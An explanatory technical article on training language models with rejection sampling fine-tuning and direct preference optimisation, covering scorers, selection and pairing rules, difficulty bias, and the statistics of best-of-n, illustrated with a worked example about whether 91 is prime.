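# Training a language model on its own filtered and ranked outputs: rejection sampling fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation as an alignment loop

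## What does it mean to train a model on its own outputs?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of writing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Part of post-training is *alignment*, which means making the model behave as its developers and users intend. Alignment requires examples of good behaviour. People can write these examples, but the model can also generate them. Developers ask it the same question several times, pick the better answers and train the model on those.

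Two methods of this kind are widely used. *Rejection sampling fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the best of its own answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. A developer can repeat either method, so that each model's answers become training data for the next. In both methods, a *scorer* picks out the better answers. The scorer may be a person, a *reward model* (a second model that gives each answer a numerical score), a *verifier* (a program or answer key used to mark answers right or wrong) or a *judge model* (a language model instructed to grade or compare answers).

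### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy* and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

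*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest way to shift a model's distribution over responses. The developer supplies a fixed set of example responses, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce −log π(y | x) over the set. This makes each example, and responses like it, more probable. The formula does not take the quality of the examples into account.

To measure how far a policy has moved, researchers use *KL divergence*. Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" (it is not, since 7 × 13 = 91), and suppose that the old policy answers "no" half the time while the new one does so nine times in ten. For each answer, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old, then average using the new probabilities as weights:

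$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats.

It also matters which model wrote the responses in the training data. *On-policy* data come from the model being trained, while *off-policy* data come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta applied rejection sampling only to its largest chat model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the large model's selected answers. Those answers were on-policy for the largest model but off-policy for the others. Even on-policy samples come from a slightly older version of the model after the first weight update, and the gap can be considerable by the end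 of a long training run.

### Turning comparisons into scores

An answer key can settle whether 91 is prime, but not whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is needlessly rude, so developers collect comparisons between answers for such questions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In the procedure it describes, the model produces two answers to a prompt, a person marks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict such choices.

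The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) be the lead of response y₁ over response y₂. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To build the reward model, a developer typically takes a copy of the language model, replaces the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and trains it to reduce −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

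This formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a 2 on another. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption unreasonable for comparisons pooled from many people, though most of the paper uses it too.

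### One round, with one prompt

A *round* is one pass of sampling, scoring, selecting and training. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in the field. Laboratories differ in the details, but their procedures are similar enough to explain by following a single prompt through a round.

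1. **Prompts.** The developer chooses a set of prompts, often thousands. One of them is "Is 91 a prime number? Explain."
2. **Samples.** The current policy gives four responses. Response A is "no, because 7 × 13 = 91". Response B is "no, because 91 is divisible by 3", which is the right answer for a false reason. C and D both answer "yes".
3. **Scores.** An answer key passes A and B and fails C and D. A good reward model would separate A from B as well, with scores of perhaps 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.2.
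4. **Selection.** For rejection sampling fine-tuning, the developer keeps A alone, or everything that passed the key. For DPO, the developer forms a *preference pair*, with A as the chosen response and, say, D as the rejected one.
5. **Training.** SFT makes the kept responses more probable. DPO makes the policy favour A over D more strongly than a frozen *reference model* does, usually the policy as it stood before training.

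The updated policy then goes back to step 2. It now answers "no" more often, so further training on this prompt will improve it less. But it may now occasionally succeed on a harder prompt that the old policy failed every time, which gives the scorer a good answer to select. Developers who use a reward model often have to update that too, because it was trained on an older policy's answers. For this reason, Meta kept collecting human comparisons of answers from the latest version of its chat model.

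### Why the loop is not circular

Without step 4 it would be. Suppose that the developer trained on all four responses. SFT pushes the weights in the direction that makes each sampled response more probable, and the average push over everything the policy might say is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. The pushes cancel. Swamy and colleagues make the equivalent observation about reinforcement learning, where giving every response the same reward should leave the policy as it was.

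In practice the samples are finite, so the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. If a policy gives two responses equal probability, four samples may contain three of one and one of the other. Training moves the policy towards this chance imbalance, and the next round samples from the updated policy. A rare response loses probability in each round in which it isn't sampled, until it disappears. Researchers call this degradation *model collapse*.

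Selection changes the distribution the model is trained to match. If the answer key passes half of the policy's responses, every failing response has probability zero in the new distribution, and every passing response has twice its former probability. More generally, the KL divergence of the kept distribution from the old policy is −ln(share accepted) nats, here ln 2, or 0.69. The model learns only the differences that the scorer can detect. The answer key doesn't check explanations, so A and B both double in probability, and the false reason gains exactly as much as the true one.

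Experiments support this. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unverified synthetic samples, fifty times as many examples as its generator had learned from, did worse than the generator. When a perfect scorer chose the samples, accuracy nearly doubled. An imperfect scorer also helped. On a scale of selection quality where 0.5 is random choice and 1 is perfect, the trained model overtook its generator at about 0.6. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), which summarises this line of work, adds that training on a verified subset has in some settings worked better than training on the full human-written dataset.

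Over many rounds, a model trained on its own filtered outputs can take on the errors of an imperfect scorer. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients from data. The scorer has a slightly wrong estimate of the coefficients and accepts a synthetic data point only if the point is close enough to what that estimate predicts. At first the filter helps, because it removes random error faster than it adds bias. In the long run, however, the model's estimate converges on the scorer's estimate rather than the true coefficients. Making the scorer stricter changes only how fast this happens.

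The paper reports the same pattern beyond regression, in a small language model that writes summaries and in an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered images, the generator drew digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. Without the filter, its digits degraded badly and lost their variety.

As an easy check, Lambert suggests training a second model on responses picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the scorer's picks does no better, either the scorer or the pool of samples provides no useful signal.

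A reward model contains no more information than the comparisons that trained it, and Swamy and colleagues stress that sampling from the policy cannot add any. They prove that, under ideal conditions, training the policy directly on the comparisons gives the same result as training a reward model and using it to score the policy's samples. In practice, however, methods that score fresh samples keep performing better. After testing several explanations on a summarisation task, they found most support for a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that on many problems recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. A reward model can learn the simpler skill from limited data, and using it to score samples then leads to better answers. They do not claim to have ruled out every other explanation.

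The gap also explains how a model can improve by scoring itself, if it recognises good answers more reliably than it gives them. When the scorer is an answer key, a person or a separately trained reward model, knowledge from outside the policy enters in every round. A model that grades its own answers has only what it already knows and any grading instructions people wrote, so nothing outside it corrects the mistakes it makes both when answering and when grading. The term "self-improvement" covers both arrangements. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), requires only that the loop run without continuous human labelling, and explicitly allows outside verifiers and reward models.

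### Where the loop came from

The term *rejection sampling* comes from statistics, where it means drawing samples from an easy distribution and discarding those that fail a test, so that the rest follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. A precursor of the looping form is Expert Iteration, a reinforcement learning method in which an apprentice learns to imitate a slower expert and then replaces it.

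Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit that method as the inspiration for *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of reasoning and then 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept only the reasoning that led to the correct answer. In each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the newly kept text, so only the data carried over between rounds, not the weights.

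On its own, this loop stalled because questions the model always got wrong produced no training examples. The researchers therefore revealed the correct answer, had the model reason towards it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. Nobody checked the reasoning itself, so answers like response B could end up in the training data.

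*STaR* dealt with questions that have a known answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) extended the use of self-generated data to harmful requests. Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies according to about ten written principles.

DPO followed in May 2023. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model and then adjusts the policy to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and they showed that a single classification loss on preference pairs has the same optimum. They used one fixed batch of pairs, but the method becomes a loop when a developer draws new pairs from each new policy. In July 2023 Meta published *Llama 2*, whose early chat versions relied on rejection sampling fine-tuning alone. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described combining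 rejection sampling fine-tuning with DPO over several rounds for a model with 405 billion parameters.

### Why developers adopted it

One reason to train a model on its own outputs was cost. Expert-written answers are expensive, while a model can produce another thousand attempts overnight and a verifier can mark them for almost nothing. Human comparisons also cost money, and *Llama 2* used more than a million of them. Bai and colleagues used a short list of principles so that they could change what counted as harmless without collecting new labels each time. Yang and colleagues add a reason that matters more as models improve: once a model matches its human supervisors in some field, it may learn little from their feedback.

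Engineers also wanted a more reliable training method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this work, has to generate text during training and keep several models running at once. Rejection sampling separates generation from training, so a team can generate and inspect a dataset first and then run ordinary fine-tuning on it. Meta chose SFT, rejection sampling and DPO for Llama 3 because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale".

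The last advantage is that the data are already in the model's own style. A human expert's answer differs from the model's answers in quality, vocabulary, length, layout and the facts it takes for granted, and SFT pulls the model towards all of these at once. If a filter instead passes one in four of the model's own responses, the target distribution has a KL divergence of only ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, from the current policy, however long the responses are. Habits of phrasing that don't affect the score stay the same on average.

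## How are a model's outputs scored, filtered and paired?

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts, about 165,000 in total, for a single round of DPO. In SFT and DPO, the model learns only from what ends up in the dataset, so much of what it learns in a round depends on how the developer narrows down the responses.

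### Assembling the candidates

The scorer limits the choice of prompts. A verifier needs questions with known answers or tests. A reward model is most reliable on prompts like those it was trained on, so Khaki and colleagues took their prompts from similar preference datasets. Lambert says the simplest option is to reuse the prompts from the earlier SFT stage, though this can cause some overfitting.

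The number of samples drawn per prompt varies. NVIDIA's example configuration for rejection sampling draws 8 and keeps the best one. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on a commercial model from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes drawing 16 and using a reward model to form one pair from them, in each of two rounds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew 64 in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. The best response in a larger pool tends to be better, but each extra sample adds less improvement and takes the same amount of compute.

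The sampling temperature T controls how much the samples vary. Before drawing a token, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If only two tokens are possible and one has an 80% chance, sampling at T = 0.7 raises that chance to 88%. Liu and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and Khaki and colleagues at 1. A temperature that is too low produces near-copies, whose scores give little basis for choosing among them, while one that is too high produces mostly bad samples.

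Published accounts give little detail about cleaning. Lambert mentions removing duplicates in passing and leaves such choices to experiment. Removing responses cut off by the length limit is an obvious step, because a model trained on them learns to stop mid-sentence. Whether to remove duplicates is less clear. If six of eight samples are the same correct sentence, keeping all six preserves how often the policy produces it, while keeping one gives the rarer wordings equal weight. A preference pair made of two identical responses provides no training signal, because their terms in the DPO loss cancel.

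### What each kind of scorer costs and gets wrong

| Scorer | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Paid time for every comparison | Raters disagree with one another, and often favour longer answers |
| Reward model | A set of comparisons to train it, then one quick pass per response | Ranks many pairs the opposite way from people; less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Verifier | Questions with answers or tests, then almost nothing | Passes right answers with false reasoning; fails right answers in an unexpected format |
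| Judge model with written criteria | A longer computation, or a fee, for every judgement | Favours length or a position in the prompt; small models apply the criteria badly |

People cannot score 165,000 responses per round, and one rater's judgement is not very reliable. To evaluate their finished models, Liu and colleagues showed each item to three human raters and took a majority vote. To build training data, developers mostly train a reward model on human comparisons.

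Reward models make many mistakes. The 11-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used agreed with the human choice on 73% of pairs of forum-post summaries and 70% of pairs of assistant replies, where guessing would give 50%. A second reward model from a different model family, which they used as a judge, reached 76% and 70%. Part of the error comes from disagreement among raters, since no model can reliably predict a choice on which they are split. The figures also average over easy and hard pairs, and the error rate should be much lower where one response is plainly worse.

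A judge model needs no additional training data. The developer writes down the criteria, for example that an explanation must contain a true factorisation, and asks the model for a grade or a preference. Changing the criteria only requires editing the prompt. Khaki and colleagues cite agreement of over 80% between GPT-4's verdicts and human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. However, the labels can be expensive. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, put the cost of GPT-4 labels in one earlier project at $34,000. They also found that choosing training pairs by GPT-4's scores did not stop the trained policy from favouring long responses, and sometimes strengthened that tendency.

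### Choosing responses to imitate

Lambert compares two selection rules on a small table of reward-model scores, with four responses to each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

*Best-of-n* keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In this table, those responses score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the top five responses across all prompts gives a higher average score, but it keeps two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. A third option is to keep every response that meets a score threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would keep eight responses here, and the size of the dataset would depend on the threshold the developer chose.

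A reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, but thresholds and overall rankings compare them across prompts. The responses to a prompt may score low because they are poor, or because the reward model happens to give low scores on that prompt. Best-of-n avoids this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt, but it keeps a response even when all of them are bad.

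Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model for one round, either on the best response or on every response with a rescaled score above 0.7. An AI judge then compared the model's outputs with the reference texts from the original fine-tuning data. For summaries, the model won 54% of comparisons when trained on the best response and 34% when trained on every response above the threshold. For assistant replies, the figures were 25% and 16%. The test used only one threshold, so a better one might narrow the gap.

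A verifier usually gives every passing response the same score, so they can't be ranked, and the natural rule is to keep them all.

### Why easy prompts crowd out hard ones

This rule skews the dataset toward easier prompts. Suppose the developer draws 8 responses per prompt. A prompt that the policy solves 25% of the time yields 2 correct responses on average, which is 25 times the 0.08 from a prompt that it solves 1% of the time. The harder prompt usually supplies no training examples, since all eight attempts fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

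*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set made by rejection sampling from the MATH collection of competition problems. MetaMathQA's makers had drawn the same number of responses for every problem. At the hardest of the five difficulty levels, 51.1% of problems had no correct response in the dataset. The original collection had more problems at that level than at any other, but they accounted for only 10.5% of the new responses.

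The easiest remedy is to cap the number of responses kept per prompt. If the developer keeps at most one correct response per prompt, the prompt with a 25% success rate contributes an example 90% of the time and the prompt with a 1% success rate does so 8% of the time. The ratio between their contributions falls from 25 to about 12. However, a cap can't supply an answer that the policy never produced. Rebalancing, which gives the surviving hard examples more weight or repeats them, has the same limit and also relies heavily on a few texts.

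When a prompt has too few correct responses, the only way to get more is to keep sampling. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, 230 samples give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. Tong and colleagues tried two ways of deciding how much to sample each problem. The first kept sampling until every problem had 40 correct responses. The second set each problem's quota of correct responses in proportion to its failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest, with at least one for every easy problem. Both stopped at a maximum number of tries.

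They compared these datasets with an ordinary one of the same size (about 590,000 examples) on six mathematics benchmarks. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 35.2% after training on the ordinary set, 38.7% with equal quotas and 39.7% with quotas weighted by difficulty. The gain was only about one point for a model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pre-training. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, the Llama model scored 0.6 points lower with the difficulty-weighted set than with the ordinary one. All the responses came from a separate mathematics model, so these results are evidence about selection rather than about a model improving on its own answers.

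Guaranteeing one correct response per easy problem added about 8 points on GSM8K when the training set was small. Adding one extra response per hard problem to the ordinary dataset made little difference on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples each.

This took about 150 million samples, or 160 days of work for one A100 graphics processor. Most of that work was for the last few problems. With equal quotas, about 5 million samples would have filled the quota for over 90% of the problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) limits the computation by sampling in stages, for example with 2 attempts per problem at first, then 10 and finally 100 for the harder ones.

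For DPO with a reward model, *OPTune* (2024) also focuses on prompts where the policy does badly, generating new responses in each round only for the prompts whose current responses score lowest. This reduces the amount of generation, but it again compares scores across prompts, so it may pick some prompts whose responses score low for reasons unrelated to quality.

### What false positives do to the kept set

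Extra sampling on hard prompts also collects more of the verifier's mistakes. Let p be the policy's true success rate on a prompt, and suppose that the verifier passes every right response and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of wrong responses among those kept is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With f = 2%, wrong responses make up 6% of those marked correct for a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of the time, and 66% for one that it solves 1% of the time. Drawing more samples does not change these proportions. In a hundred attempts at the harder prompt, an average of one right response and about two wrong ones are marked correct.

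In the extreme case, the policy cannot solve the problem at all. With 8 samples, the prompt would probably have dropped out of the dataset, but with 8,000 it enters with a full quota of wrong answers that were marked correct. An error in the answer key has a similar effect. Good answers fail, so the problem looks very hard, and a rule that favours difficult problems gives it the largest quota of responses, all matching the wrong key. Capping the number of attempts therefore protects data quality as well as limiting compute, and a response marked correct only after thousands of attempts is worth checking again.

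What counts as a false positive depends on what the developer wants to teach. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five. A correct guess is a false positive if the model is supposed to learn to reason, but not if it only has to give answers.

A reward model has no pass mark, so its errors affect selection differently. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response, and with many samples its score is often too high. Drawing more samples increases the bias towards responses that the reward model overrates.

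### Pairing right answers with wrong ones

DPO needs contrast. When the scorer is a verifier, the developer pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, so a prompt that the policy always solves is as useless as one that it never solves. With 16 samples, the chance of getting at least one of each is

$$1 - 0.75^{16} - 0.25^{16} \approx 99\%$$

at a success rate of 25%. At a success rate of 1% the same sum gives only 15%, and by symmetry it also gives 15% at 99%. The fine-tuning data lean towards easy prompts, but these pairs lean towards prompts of middling difficulty.

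Using every possible pair strengthens this tendency. Sixteen samples for a prompt with success rate p give an average of 240p(1 − p) pairs with one right and one wrong response, which is 45 pairs at a 25% success rate and 2.4 at 1%. Limiting each prompt to one pair makes prompts' contributions much more equal.

### Pairing by score gap

With a reward model, the simplest rule pairs the response with the highest score against the one with the lowest. This uses 2 of the 16 responses and discards the rest. RS-DPO, the method of Khaki and colleagues, uses every pair that has a large enough gap:

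1. Draw 16 responses to the prompt from the SFT model.
2. Give each response a score r with the reward model.
3. For every two responses i and j, compute σ((rᵢ − rⱼ)/τ), where τ is a scaling constant.
4. If the result is above a threshold η, add the pair to the dataset with i as the chosen response.
5. After doing this for all prompts, train the SFT model on the pairs with DPO.

With τ = 1, the quantity in step 3 is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer i to j. Setting η = 0.85 therefore keeps the pairs where the reward model's estimate of that probability is above 85%, which requires i to score more than 1.73 points higher than j.

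The four responses to "Is 91 a prime number?" have scores of 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B, −1.0 for C and −1.2 for D. At η = 0.85, the rule keeps only A over C and A over D. B over D, with a lead of 1.7, just misses. At η = 0.80, the required lead falls to 1.39 and five of the six possible pairs qualify, including A over B, the only pair that trains the model to tell a true reason from a false one.

Khaki and colleagues trained the same model on data built using several rules. GPT-4 graded the resulting models' MT-Bench responses from 1 to 10. For AlpacaEval, it compared their responses to 300 questions with those of an older OpenAI model.

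| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| SFT on the best of 16 | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's original pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| DPO, best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
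| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The win rates have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the lead of RS-DPO at η = 0.85 over the simple best-against-worst rule could be due to chance. The loosest threshold gave the highest win rate on these prompts, but on a second set, moving from 0.85 to 0.80 lowered the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. There is stronger evidence that pairs of the model's own responses work better than the pairs that came with the dataset, since they did so with the same number of examples.

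The number of pairs that pass the threshold also depends on the quality of the reward model. A reward model trained on less data gave most responses similar scores, so at η = 0.85 it produced only 11,458 pairs, compared with 33,755 from the better-trained one. A developer who swaps the reward model may therefore need to adjust η to keep the dataset the same size.

### Statistical rejection sampling

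RSO, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes which responses are available for pairing. In theory, DPO estimates the best policy most accurately from pairs sampled from that policy, which nobody has yet. "Best" here means the policy with the best trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence from the starting model, with β setting the exchange rate. Relative to the starting model, this policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Rejection sampling in the original statistical sense can imitate it: draw responses from the starting model and accept each with probability

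$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted.

Among the responses about 91, A is always accepted. At β = 0.5, the first pass accepts B 5% of the time and C and D almost never. At β = 5, it accepts B 74% of the time and C and D more than half the time. As β approaches zero, the rule selects only the top scores, and as β grows, it accepts everything. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of trust in the reward model, which should be smaller when the scores are more accurate. They tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and found 0.5 best for summaries. The DPO loss has its own β, which they set to 0.05.

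In their experiments, the rule reduced 64 candidates to 8, which they paired at random and ranked with the reward model. The resulting policy won 71.9% of comparisons against the reference summaries, as judged by an AI. Eight unfiltered samples gave 69.0%, and human-labelled pairs from other models gave 67.7%. Using all 64 unfiltered samples gave 68.8%, so the benefit came from the filter rather than the larger pool.

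Human raters saw a bigger difference than the AI judge did. Asked to pick the best of three summaries, they chose the one from the RSO policy 48% of the time, the one from the policy trained on human-labelled pairs 21%, and the one based on unfiltered samples 10%. The AI judge had ranked the last two in the opposite order, so a selection rule that wins by a point or two under an automatic judge may not win with people.

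### Selection by the policy's own margin

SeRA, the method of Ko and colleagues, does without a separate scorer after the first round. DPO training changes the probabilities of responses relative to a reference model, and SeRA uses those changes as a score. For a pair with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the *implicit reward margin* is

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

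If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is 2 ln 2, or about 1.4.

The first round is ordinary DPO on an existing preference dataset. Before each later round, SeRA computes the margin of every pair in that dataset and keeps the 70% with the largest margins. It also samples new responses from the current policy, pairs the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest, and fills the remaining 30% with the new pairs that have the largest margins. The score also includes the changes from the previous round, to reduce the biases of any single version of the policy.

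SeRA keeps pairs with wide margins because networks tend to learn the main pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions. If the policy still orders a pair against its label after a round of training, the label may be wrong. Ko and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 20% or 40% of pairs. SeRA did better than the alternatives on most benchmarks, and its lead over plain DPO was much larger than with the original labels.

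With Claude 3 as judge, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with SeRA on the original labels beat its SFT starting point on 73% of test prompts, compared with 60% for DPO and 64% for DPO repeated over several rounds. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SeRA no longer had a clear advantage over repeated DPO, scoring less than 3 points higher on two of the four test sets and about 2 points lower on the other two. Training only on self-generated pairs did worse than mixing them with the originally labelled pairs.

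### Do elaborate selection rules pay?

SeRA must generate and score responses to every prompt before it can discard any. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reduce that work with a method called DOTA, which chooses the prompts first and generates responses only for those. They argue that a wide score gap doesn't reliably identify useful pairs, because the policy learns little from a pair if it already favours the better response. DOTA instead looks for pairs that would produce a large gradient, meaning a large change to the model's weights. Calculating this exactly requires both the policy and the reference model, but as long as the two stay close, a ratio of probabilities under the policy alone is a good approximation and takes a single pass. On three models with up to 8 billion parameters and 13 downstream tasks, DOTA matched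 training on all the data with about a third of the computation.

SeRA and DOTA select pairs in nearly opposite ways. SeRA keeps the labelled pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin, while DOTA selects those the policy has yet to learn. Label noise may explain how both can work. If many labels are wrong, a pair on which the policy disagrees with the label is often mislabelled, but if the labels are reliable, the policy can still learn from that pair.

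Studies also disagree somewhat on whether the quality of the chosen or the rejected response matters more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that improving the chosen responses improves the result whatever the quality of the rejected ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this with a simplified model of training, in which more frequent good responses strengthen the learning signal. Results from Khaki and colleagues suggest that the rejected response matters too. Their best-against-worst and best-against-random datasets had identical chosen responses, but the model trained on the first scored 5.34 on MT-Bench, while the model trained on the second scored 5.07, below the starting model. A random rejected response is sometimes nearly as good as the chosen one, which makes its label close to noise. The rejected response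 should therefore be clearly worse than the chosen one, though not necessarily terrible.

In theory, the way the two responses are sampled can also change how fast DPO learns. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove that, with exact gradients, sampling responses uniformly shrinks the error by a constant factor per step, whereas a sampler that adapts to the current policy roughly squares the error, which reduces it faster once it is small. Exact gradients are not available in practice, but a modified version of their sampler beat ordinary DPO by over 7.4% on a safety dataset.

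*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt the benefit of active pair selection. It compares two ways of choosing which pairs to label when running DPO on fresh samples from four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest implicit reward gap, while the other method picked pairs at random. A scorer decided which response was better in both cases, so the experiment tested the choice of pairs and not the value of scoring.

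Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate, whether the scorer was a small reward model or one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh samples from a capable model are informative enough for a small random selection to suffice. This is compatible with SeRA, since much of that method involves filtering an older dataset with doubtful labels. The result suggests that a developer with fresh samples and a good scorer can start with random pairs and look for evidence of a benefit before adopting a more elaborate method.

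Their one clear exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. With random pairs and a weak scorer, it lost an average of 12 points on general benchmarks, with wide variation between runs, compared with 0.4 points with active selection. For the other models, the scorer mattered more than the pairing rule. Policies trained on the weak scorer's labels often beat the starting model in over 90% of comparisons judged by that scorer, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

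## What does rejection sampling fine-tuning do to the model?

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the model with ordinary SFT, which moves it towards the distribution its training examples came from. The effect therefore depends on the distribution of the kept responses and on how closely the trained model matches it in practice.

### With a verifier, the target is the model's own correct answers

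Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. As with the answer key for 91, every correct response gains by the same factor:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y \mid x)/p & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The target of rejection sampling fine-tuning is the policy's own distribution, conditioned on the final answer being correct. Suppose a policy correctly says that 91 is not prime in 25% of its responses, giving the true factorisation in 20% and a false reason in 5%. In the target distribution, those shares become 80% and 20%. A model that matched the target would always give the right answer, but it would have learned no new arithmetic.

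SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the kept responses. This average equals the KL divergence of this target from the trained policy, plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when the two match. But this direction of the divergence only lightly penalises probability left on wrong answers. A policy that keeps 10% of its probability on wrong answers and otherwise matches the target has a divergence of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, whereas the divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any one of the correct responses.

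### With a score, the target is the best of n

With a reward model, the usual selection rule is best-of-n. Let F(s) be the probability that a single response scores s or less. The best of n responses scores s or less only if all n do, so the probability of this is F(s)ⁿ. With n = 4, the selected response comes from the bottom half of the policy's responses 1/16 of the time and from the top quarter 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

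If no two samples ever tie, a response that outscores a share u of the policy's responses becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. For n = 4 the very best response gains a factor of four, a median response loses half its probability, and one at the 25th percentile falls to a sixteenth. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the new distribution gives the KL divergence from the old policy:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

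Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. Even when every distinct response has a different score, a policy can produce the same response twice, and the duplicates tie. The simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The KL divergence of its best-of-n distribution from the original model can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

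The four responses about 91 show the same thing. Suppose the policy gives only those four, each 25% of the time. Best-of-4 then produces A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is 0.59 nats.

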